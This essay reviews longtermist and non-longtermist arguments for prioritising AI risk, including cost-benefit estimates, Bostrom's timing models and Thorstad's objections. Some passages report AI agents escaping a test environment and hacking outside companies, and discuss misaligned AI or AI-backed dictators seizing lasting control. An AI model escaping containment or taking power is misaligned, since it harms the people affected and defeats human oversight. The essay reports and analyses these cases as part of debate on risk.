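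Greaves and MacAskill work out a case in which reducing AI risk saves fewer lives per dollar than bednets. If the future holds 10^14 lives, the existential risk from AI is only 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves an expected 0.001 lives, a twenty-fifth of the figure for bednets. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but concede that this is contentious. They also stress that the argument depends on how little the world was spending. In 2020, Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation in the field, spent less than $30 million on AI risk, so $1 billion would have covered more than thirty years of its AI risk grants at that rate. The first billion dollars should do more good than the tenth, so using their figure today requires accounting for what others have spent since.

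Estimates of the expected number of future lives also have to allow for later catastrophes, because saving humanity this century is worth less if something else will probably destroy it in the next.

### From what is best to what we ought to do

So far the argument is only about which options are best. To show that people ought to choose them, Greaves and MacAskill add two premises. The first is that one ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, the option involves no serious wrongdoing, and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor. The second is that these conditions hold for the most important decisions people in rich countries face today, such as where to give money or what career to pursue.

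The first premise is weaker than the Stakes Principle that Mogensen rejects. It allows absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture, and absolute permissions, such as letting a mother spend her savings on her child's operation. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view would justify atrocities for the sake of the long-term future. They also think there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good.

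A critic might reply that tiny benefits to each of an enormous number of people cannot add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. His fighting would make almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, yet many people think he should fight because so much is at stake overall. This is a good answer to someone who refuses to add up small benefits at all, but it is less convincing when the alternative is saving people from malaria. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

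The second premise is most plausible for someone who has already decided how much to give to charity and is choosing where to send it. Switching from bednets to AI safety costs that donor nothing extra. It is harder to say how much a person or society should give in total. Greaves and MacAskill leave that to the existing debate about how demanding morality is, but they think rich societies are far from the limit.

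### Ending the future or fixing its values

AI interests longtermists for two reasons. It could end humanity's future, as an asteroid or a pandemic could. It could also settle which values guide civilisation for as long as it lasts, an outcome usually called value lock-in.

Dictators have always had to rely on other people, and they eventually die. Greaves and MacAskill describe how a ruler with superintelligent AI might escape both limits. An AI police force could stop rebellions, and an AI army would never stage a coup. Before he died, the ruler could hand control to an AI successor that shared his goals, either programmed by engineers or learned from his speech and behaviour. That successor could last indefinitely, because software does not age and can keep copying itself. A misaligned AI that took power for its own purposes could last just as long.

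Lock-in gives many people with a person-affecting view a reason to care about the far future. If a large population will exist either way, then on most theories it is better for those people to have good lives than miserable ones. The argument also applies if the future is likely to be bad on the whole. Preventing extinction might then do harm, but improving the values of a civilisation that will exist anyway would still do good.

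It is less clear whether an AI takeover would be as bad as extinction. Greaves and MacAskill think an AI in control might settle the stars and create an enormous population of other AIs, which they think would probably matter morally. If those AIs flourished, a strict utilitarian might find the outcome far better than extinction, or even better than a human future. The 0.1% in the calculation covers only catastrophes at least as bad as extinction, so one cannot simply replace it with an estimate of the chance that AI takes control.

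### Better futures

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, his August 2025 introduction to a Forethought essay series, MacAskill observes that altruists who care about the future have mostly tried to ensure humanity survives. He now thinks they may have neglected a goal at least as important, helping humanity flourish.

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is how good we should expect the future to be if it does, as a share of the best future we could feasibly achieve. Suppose surviving is 80% and flourishing is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of two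 percentage points. Raising flourishing to 100% without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. Someone who expected a surviving civilisation to achieve 80% of its potential would find the two problems equally large. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defends the low figure in two essays with Fin Moorhouse. They argue that the best futures are a narrow target and that later generations probably won't steer towards it. A society could be rich, free and peaceful and still lose most of the value available to it, for example by mistreating a much larger population of digital minds. MacAskill also argues that lock-in is likely, and likely soon, so there may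 be little time to correct such mistakes.

The 36-fold difference compares complete solutions, which nobody can achieve. MacAskill thinks more people already work on survival than on flourishing, so extra effort on flourishing might achieve more. But he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve flourishing, and he calls this the strongest argument against his view. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark of priority". MacAskill and Trammell (2025) also conclude that they are comparable in *The basic case for better futures*. MacAskill (2026) reposted that piece in April, as *Supplement*, for a discussion week on the Effective Altruism Forum.

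How far this departs from putting existential risk first depends partly on the definition of "existential catastrophe". MacAskill uses the term for a near-total loss of value, but on the usual definition, a civilisation stuck forever at a tenth of its potential has also suffered one, even if its citizens are very happy. In practice, priority shifts away from preventing extinction and AI takeover, but much less away from AI in general. The work MacAskill finds promising includes preventing a few people from using AI to concentrate power, giving AI systems good values as well as making them correctable, and deciding what rights digital beings should have.

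Other longtermists have been asking how much their arguments establish. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves and colleagues ask contributors whether anyone can predict and control the far future, and how much longtermism would change existing priorities and institutions. In their chapter, "Minimal and Expansive Longtermism", Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two versions of the view. The standard arguments, such as the AI calculation, support only the minimal version, on which a few risks deserve much more money than they get now. These arguments do not show that far-future effects should govern most decisions, or that those effects would still come first after society had spent heavily on those risks. Greaves and Tarsney do not firmly conclude which version is more plausible, but the minimal one is enough to support prioritizing AI risk today.

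### The loss from never building advanced AI

Some longtermists worry about the opposite mistake, never building advanced AI. If settling space or defending the planet against natural disasters requires it, humanity might survive for a million years without it and still miss almost everything it could have achieved. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe. Newberry estimates 10^14 future lives for a biological civilisation confined to Earth and 10^36 for one that filled the Milky Way, so a longtermist who adds up lives should think stagnation nearly as bad as extinction.

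This is a reason to build advanced AI eventually, but little reason to hurry. Even if humanity had only 10,000 centuries left, waiting one more century for the benefits of AI would use up about 0.01% of the future. A longtermist should accept that delay if it lowered existential risk by more than about 0.01 percentage points.

The larger drawback of waiting is exposure to other dangers. By Ord's estimates, the existential risks other than AI total about 7% or 8% over the next century. If safe advanced AI would have removed half of that, a hundred-year delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about four percentage points to be worthwhile. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, so the delay would have to remove about two-fifths of it. The chance that a temporary halt would become permanent also counts against delay.

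## The case for putting AI risk first without longtermism

If AI has even a few per cent chance of killing everyone now alive, that is reason enough to want something done about it, without counting future generations. Most people who campaign about AI risk make this argument or one that rests on even weaker premises.

### What the public appeals say

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not explain why extinction would be bad. Governments already try to prevent pandemics and nuclear war for the sake of their own citizens, so the comparison requires no view about future generations.

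In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. At that level of risk, the deaths of people now living are reason enough for a ban. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises their proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose has no end date, though they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

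The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026 is much milder. More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. Because they think competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not mention extinction or future generations.

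A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that development might have to slow so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities, which is a concern about the next few years.

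Soares found the letter too soft, but even his argument relies on ordinary safety standards. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

The signatories' public reasons may differ from their private ones. thezvi thinks the full scale of the threat was deliberately left out of the letter because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. Some signatories may well be longtermists, but anyone can accept the reasons they gave without accepting longtermism.

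### A cost-benefit test for the United States

None of these appeals includes a figure for how much a government should spend. Shulman and Thornley calculate one for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They use the method that federal agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

The method starts with what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Economists ask them directly, or look at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they require for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5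 million.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than the usual 10% of humanity. They propose a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. They then multiply these figures by the lowest value of a life and apply a high discount rate.

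| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans already alive in 2025 | 80% × $646 billion | $517 billion |

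The figures are correct, apart from small rounding differences. The package passes the test even if the government ignores foreigners and everyone born after 2025. With the $11.8 million figure, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits come to $8.05 trillion, about twenty times the cost.

The weakest input is the size of the risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours in 2025, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Imagining these worlds makes the estimate easier to picture but provides no evidence for it. On the conservative figures, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, or 0.08 if only living Americans counted.

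They combine Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war into a total risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade. The package would therefore have to remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk to achieve the 0.1-point cut, and more than a quarter to achieve the 0.5-point cut. The smaller cut seems modest, but the larger one is ambitious, especially since experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

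Shulman and Thornley also estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years. They call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, but their own figure of 41,000 road deaths a year makes it about eight times. More seriously, they inflate the danger by counting all of Ord's 10% for AI as a risk of at least five billion deaths, even though it includes outcomes in which humanity loses control but most people survive. This does not directly affect the table, which uses only the assumed reduction in risk, but a smaller danger would make that reduction harder to achieve.

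Some people find it absurd to put a price on everyone's survival, but Shulman and Thornley's calculation is easier to defend than an earlier one by the judge Richard Posner. Posner took $50,000 as the value of one life when the risk is tiny and scaled it up to $600 trillion for everyone. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about lawsuits over a particle accelerator, dismisses this as senseless. Shulman and Thornley instead add up what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk. Spread over ten years, the cut each year is about half the 1-in-10,000 change that economists often ask about.

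### How much of this is a case for AI?

The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biosecurity, including a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, or 3% of the total, so the package could pass the test overall even if its AI component were worthless.

However, the AI component needs to achieve very little to justify its own cost. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of spending pays for itself if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 points. Ord's estimate of 10% over the century is roughly 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. If only three in ten AI catastrophes killed billions of people, it would have to remove 1/200. Nobody has measured whether research grants can do this, but someone would have to be quite pessimistic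 about them to reject the spending.

This supports spending more on AI safety, but it doesn't show that AI safety should come first. The argument for putting it first is that so little was being spent on it. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, while the United States alone spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. The first few billion dollars would probably buy the easiest improvements.

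Spending on pandemic prevention has better evidence behind it than spending on AI risk. Economists put the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the biosecurity measures would cost. Every argument for AI spending depends on forecasting something unprecedented, whereas pandemics as bad as Covid seem to come about once a century.

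### The ceiling on spending

A government that counts only its living citizens will limit what it spends on reducing catastrophic risk. AI accounts for about one percentage point of that risk this decade, on Shulman and Thornley's reading of Ord. By their method, removing a full point would be worth between $6.5 trillion and $16 trillion to Americans, depending on the value of a life and the discount rate. A longtermist who expected 10^14 future lives and valued them at $7 million each would pay $7 × 10^18 for the same reduction in extinction risk, which is tens of thousands of times the world's annual output.

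Shulman and Thornley think the ceiling on spending is an advantage. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would vote it out. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis could survive elections, and the ceiling would rise if countries shared the bill. For example, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

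They would also let longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to pay for things that do little for people alive today. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild. Longtermists could try to raise that amount by changing people's minds, but they should not press governments to spend more than citizens will support.

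Shulman and Thornley argue that the ceiling would reduce safety only slightly, because the best measures pass the test anyway and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and then a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Either safer laboratories or better detection would halve this to 0.5%. Adding the second measure would then remove only 0.25 percentage points more.

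This argument is more convincing for pandemics than for AI. Safety research may be cheap, but many of the people who fear AI most think only slowing or stopping its development would be adequate. That could be very expensive for people now living, and Shulman and Thornley themselves list paying researchers to abandon risky technologies among the things that only a strong longtermist government would do. If slowing AI is the measure that matters most, the ceiling could rule it out.

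### How the ranking changes

Cost-benefit analysis treats the death of everyone as the sum of individual deaths, so it leaves out the huge extra loss that Parfit saw in killing everyone rather than almost everyone. This raises the priority of nuclear war and pandemics relative to AI, because they are more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it.

The table below is a rough illustration that uses Ord's figures, as Shulman and Thornley round them, and a population of eight billion. It assumes a full-scale nuclear war would kill five billion people. For pandemics, it includes a 7% chance of one that kills a billion people, in addition to Ord's 3%.

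| Threat this century | Existential risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI, if every such catastrophe kills everyone | 10% | 800 million |
| AI, if three in ten do and the rest kill nobody | 10% | 240 million |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 310 million |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 250 million |

AI poses a hundred times as much existential risk as nuclear war, but at most about three times as many expected deaths, and slightly fewer if most AI takeovers leave people alive. Someone who counts only people alive today therefore needs to know how a takeover would affect them before ranking the two risks. Those people also care about more than survival, and being ruled by a machine, or by a dictator who owned one, might be terrible for them.

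Someone who counts only people alive today should also give more weight to threats that might arrive soon, because a disaster in 2090 would mostly kill people who have not been born yet. If advanced AI is a decade or so away, this restores some of the case for putting AI first.

### Whether living people would gain from delay

People alive today could also benefit from advanced AI, but if it is delayed, it might come too late for many of them. Bostrom, whose earlier papers concentrated on future generations, discusses this in his 2026 paper. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and illness, and superintelligence might cure both.

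His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have an average of 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. The limit is this high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, and if it added five, 11%.

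Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. In his more realistic models, people can wait while safety research reduces the danger. The web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times that maximise expected years of life.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
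| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if research makes hardly any progress, and only a short wait is needed if progress is very fast. Ord's guess of a 20% risk once such systems exist falls in the second row. Discounting future years at 3% raises the eight months in that row to 2.6 years.

The model overstates the harm of a short delay, though. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which makes the average remaining lifespan 40 years. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a current rate of only about 0.8%. The rate is this low because most people alive have decades left. At 0.8%, his formula gives a best wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but the best wait would still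 be several years. People who consider only themselves and their contemporaries may therefore have more reason to wait than his tables suggest.

People who care only about those alive today would still be much less patient than a longtermist. If superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die in a given year, delaying it by a year benefits the living only if the delay cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. For a longtermist who expects humanity to last another million years, about 0.0001 points would be enough. Damon Binder noticed the same conflict in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), in which selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity.

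The interests of living people also differ. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while a healthy 20-year-old would lose little by waiting. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour going faster. But a cure for ageing that did not require superintelligence would greatly reduce what everyone loses by waiting.

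In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he finds in the paper "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. His objection shows that people can reject the gamble for their own sake.

Jan Kulveit raised another objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that love for one's children favours waiting while love for one's parents favours hurrying, and that a wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis.

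That reply concedes a lot, because the people who have this wish are alive now. It is unclear how strong the wish is. One commenter thought that falling birth rates and cheap fossil fuels showed how little people care about the distant future, while another cited climate policy and nuclear waste storage as evidence that they do care. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many people seem to care about humanity's survival once they think about it, and a policy based on their preferences should take that into account.

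Other commenters pointed out that AI could do worse than kill people. A few powerful humans might use obedient systems to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and an extra thousand years of life would then make things worse. Bostrom's simple model leaves out this possibility, and including it would lower the risk that living people should accept, perhaps by a lot.

Bostrom says he would not defend the exclusive focus on existing people as the correct view all things considered, and that his models do not by themselves support any policy. His tentative advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then being ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He also notes that a pause could come too early and discredit later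 warnings, push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

Bostrom prefers a pause that a leading company imposes on itself, because it ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, which may not be long enough. A longer pause would need cooperation between companies or governments, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want the tools for that in place before they are needed. Someone who shared Bostrom's hopes for longer lives and gave no weight to future generations could still have signed it.

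## Philosophers' objections to longtermism

Philosophers who object to longtermism question whether anyone can predict effects over thousands of years, and whether tiny probabilities and people who may never exist should count for as much as longtermists think. They mostly don't dispute the estimates of AI risk. Some of their objections also weaken the case for working on AI risk for the sake of people alive today, while others hardly affect it.

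### How many decisions longtermism covers

Strong longtermism is a claim about "a wide class" of decisions. In *The scope of longtermism*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how wide that class is. Many critics think it is empty or nearly so. At the other extreme, Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed that people should make all decisions by their long-term effects, even what to talk about at dinner. Nick Beckstead has suggested that long-term effects might outweigh short-term ones even in a choice between two public health programmes.

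Thorstad argues that what he calls swamping options are rare. These are options whose expected long-term benefit is larger than the expected short-term effect, good or bad, of anything else one could do. Longtermism could be true without them, for example if economic growth is among the best things for both the near and the distant future, as the economist Tyler Cowen thinks. But then longtermism would change few decisions, and it would be harder to argue that the far future overrides people's ordinary duties and permissions.

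He begins with the fact that most effects fade. If the long-term impact of a donation follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of an impact larger than 50 lives is less than one in a million. The chance of affecting billions is then too small to add anything to the expected value. Very large effects dominate the calculation only if their probability falls more slowly than their size grows.

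His evidence that effects fade comes from persistence studies, a young field in which researchers look for traces of past events in the present. About half a century after American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least affected areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

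The example of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is weaker than it looks. A city can regain its old population and still stay years behind where it would otherwise have been, as the economist Philip Trammell points out in a reply to David Mathers (2025) in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. The comparisons between heavily and lightly bombed areas are better evidence, because a lasting lag should have shown up in them.

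Some effects do seem to last. Economists have claimed that the plough widened the division of labour between men and women, and that the slave trade still depresses trust and incomes in the African regions it hit hardest. Thorstad believes at least some of these claims, but other researchers dispute them, and there are few such examples. They also aren't examples of swamping. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people, so its immediate effects were at least comparable to its long-term ones.

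Even a lasting effect can't guide action if nobody can tell whether it will be good or bad. The Romans who sacked Carthage could have foreseen that they were changing the balance of power for a very long time, but not whether people two thousand years later would be better off for it, which is hard to say even today. When good and bad possibilities are about equally likely, they cancel out in the expected value. Thorstad calls this "washing out", although Greaves and MacAskill use the same phrase for effects that fade.

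He expects a lot of cancellation because people have little evidence about the distant future. A research assistant who looked for assessments of long-range forecasts found some covering 20 or 30 years, with mixed results, but no credible ones covering a century or more outside a few scientific fields. Most economists would refuse to predict how a policy will affect China's GDP in 374 years. Longtermists have an even harder task, because the value of a society depends on health, poverty, political stability and much else.

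In the journal version, Thorstad illustrates the point with a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Suppose the true values of the available acts follow a bell curve around zero with variance σ_U², and a forecast equals the true value plus a random error with variance σ_ε². Someone who sees a forecast of s should then expect a true value of D × s, where D = 1/(1 + σ_ε²/σ_U²). If the errors are typically three times as large as the true values, D is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and someone who sees a forecast of 1,000 lives saved should expect 100. But D never reaches zero. With 10^14 future lives at stake, even a net increase of one in a trillion in the chance of survival is worth 100 lives in expectation, so the good and bad possibilities would have to cancel almost perfectly to make the far future irrelevant.

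Thorstad's remaining argument is that people choose from short lists of options. Someone running down an alley from masked attackers might consider turning left, turning right and fighting, but not notice that she could break a weak pipe and spray them with steam. It seems harsh to say that she acted wrongly. If one option in 1,000 is a swamping option, a list of a dozen has only about a 1.2% chance of including one, while a list of a million almost certainly includes many. Perhaps saving the sight of seventeen particular children on exactly the right days would change the course of history, but a donor choosing among half a dozen charities that prevent blindness has no practical way to find them.

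In the talk, Thorstad concedes that none of this affects a donor who is free to choose any cause, because she can look for a project whose long-term benefit comes about in a single, well-understood way. His example is the Spaceguard Survey, a set of US projects that has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Extinction would be permanent, and astronomers can predict orbits a century ahead.

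### The asteroid calculation

The survey cost about $70 million. Thorstad takes the lowest of the common estimates of future lives, 10^13, and assumes a one-in-a-million chance that early warning prevents extinction. He calculates a cost of $7 per future life saved, compared with several thousand dollars per life for the best short-term charities.

That is correct if one in a million is the overall chance that the survey averts extinction. But Thorstad describes it as the chance *if* a large asteroid strikes, and such strikes happen only about once in 6,000 centuries.

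| | If one in a million is the overall chance | If it is the chance given a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of averting extinction this century | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 6 billion |
| Expected future lives saved, out of 10^13 | 10 million | about 1,700 |
| Cost per life | $7 | $42,000 |

Thorstad writes in a footnote to the journal version that he multiplied by the probability of an impact, but his $7 figure leaves that probability out. With it included, the survey costs $42,000 a life, about ten times as much as bednets. The survey would cost about the same as bednets if there were about 10^14 future lives, and 42 cents a life if there were 10^18. All these figures assume that a warning would always be enough to save humanity. If it were enough only one time in a thousand, the costs would be a thousand times higher.

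The correction does not weaken Thorstad's argument that swamping options are rare, but it makes his concession less secure, because even his best example now requires a future larger than the cautious estimate.

Trammell thinks the concession settles the matter in longtermists' favour. He argues that anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to asteroid monitoring, so if monitoring does more good than bednets, every such decision falls within the scope of longtermism. On his view, the rarity of swamping options doesn't matter if everybody already knows of one. This argument has little force against Thorstad's talk, which exempts donors who can choose any cause, but it has some force against the journal version, which no longer states that exemption. It still requires monitoring to do more good than bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for finding the remaining large asteroids,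 monitoring does so only if the future holds more than about 10^17 lives. Another participant in the discussion that Mathers began suspected that monitoring already had the money it needed.

Greaves and Tarsney raise the possibility that longtermism applies even to everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast. A person could buy cheaper cereal and donate the savings to reduce existential risk, and if the stakes are astronomical, that donation may matter more than anything else about the meal. Thorstad answers that this is plausible only if reducing the risk is perhaps ten or twenty orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. He doubts that it is, partly because humanity would still face other risks.

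The economist Karthik Tadepalli complained in the same forum discussion that longtermists use asteroids to defend their view but mostly work on AI. Trammell said he was not defending AI work, and the journal version gives several reasons why the defence might not apply to it. AI companies are so large and well funded that philanthropists may barely influence them. The work can also backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful, but they may have helped pay for dangerous systems. Longtermists lost their seats on OpenAI's board in late 2023 after a dispute. Longtermist lobbying for limits on chip exports to China may also have worsened relations between the US and China.

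These are serious reasons to doubt particular grants, and they apply equally to someone who counts only living people. But she can set aside most of Thorstad's arguments about fading effects and distant forecasts, because she doesn't need to predict what happens in the year 3000 to have reason to prevent a catastrophe in 2040.

### Cluelessness

Thorstad's cancellation argument works best when people have no reason to expect an act's distant effects to be good rather than bad. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts that this is true of many everyday acts. Helping someone across a road holds up a few cars, which changes when people meet and eventually who is born, but the changes are as likely to be good as bad.

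Knowing what to do is harder when there are substantial reasons on both sides. Saving children from malaria might increase the population, or it might lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population might speed up economic growth or put more strain on the environment. A donor can't assume that these effects cancel out, and she has no good way to weigh them.

In a conference talk, *Why should effective altruists embrace uncertainty?*, MacAskill (2018) told his audience that most of the impact of their actions lay in very long-term effects they couldn't predict. He also reminded them how much their community had changed its mind. Bostrom's 2002 list of routes to sudden extinction had put the misuse of nanotechnology first, but by 2018, according to MacAskill, researchers had come to agree that the argument about nanotechnology was very much overblown. Those who now put AI first could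 be making a similar mistake.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses the maximality rule to show how much trouble this causes. Suppose the evidence is too weak to support a single set of probabilities, so a reasonable person considers several. Under the rule, she may choose any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every set.

Suppose that giving $100 to AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion on one set of probabilities, and raises it by the same amount on another because the research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. With 10^14 future lives at stake, the expected result is 100 lives saved on the first set and 100 lost on the second. Spending the money on a concert ticket is worse than giving it on the first set and better on the second, so the donor may do either. Mogensen suggests that a longtermist may not even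 be able to show that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better charity than the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. He concludes that nobody has a compelling decision theory that gives serious weight to the far future, accounts for how uncertain it is, and still supports effective altruists' usual priorities.

Longtermists can fairly reply that this is no argument for bednets, because preventing malaria has obscure long-term effects too. A donor who cares about the far future can't ignore those effects just because the near-term benefits are easy to count. MacAskill recommended doing more research, keeping options open, and favouring acts that look good from many points of view, such as lowering the chance of a war between great powers. Preventing extinction keeps many options open, so his advice seems to favour working on existential risk, provided longtermists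 can tell which acts reduce it.

It is often unclear how an action would affect the risk of an AI catastrophe. Safety research, limits on chip exports and investment in a careful company could each raise or lower it. A health minister who cared only about the next fifty years would still have to decide which of them to support, and she might get it wrong. But she would have an easier problem than a longtermist, who must also ask whether a surviving humanity would spread happiness or misery through the galaxy.

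### Fanaticism

Even the asteroid survey has only a one-in-six-billion chance of averting extinction on the corrected figures. Many people who accept expected value for ordinary decisions stop trusting it when probabilities are about this small.

In *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, one effective altruist calculates that if the future holds 10^24 lives, spending $100 to lower existential risk by 2.5 in 10^26 does as much good as spending it on bednets. At that rate, it would be worth spending a year of the United States' economic output to cut the risk by about one in 200 trillion.

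In a summary of the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's work for the Global Priorities Institute, Riley Harris describes a donor with £1,500. She can buy mosquito nets and very probably save a life, or she can fund a plan to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life could continue indefinitely. Even the planners admit that this is probably physically impossible. Suppose the plan has a one in 10^20 chance of producing 10^30 good lives. Its expected value is then ten billion lives (10^30 ÷ 10^20), against roughly one for the nets, but most people would still buy the nets.

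*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that refusing such gambles is even harder to justify than accepting them. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better than a certainty of saving one, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred seems better still. If each further step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives saved by ten, each looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. Someone who prefers saving one life for certain to that final gamble must reject at least one of these apparent improvements.

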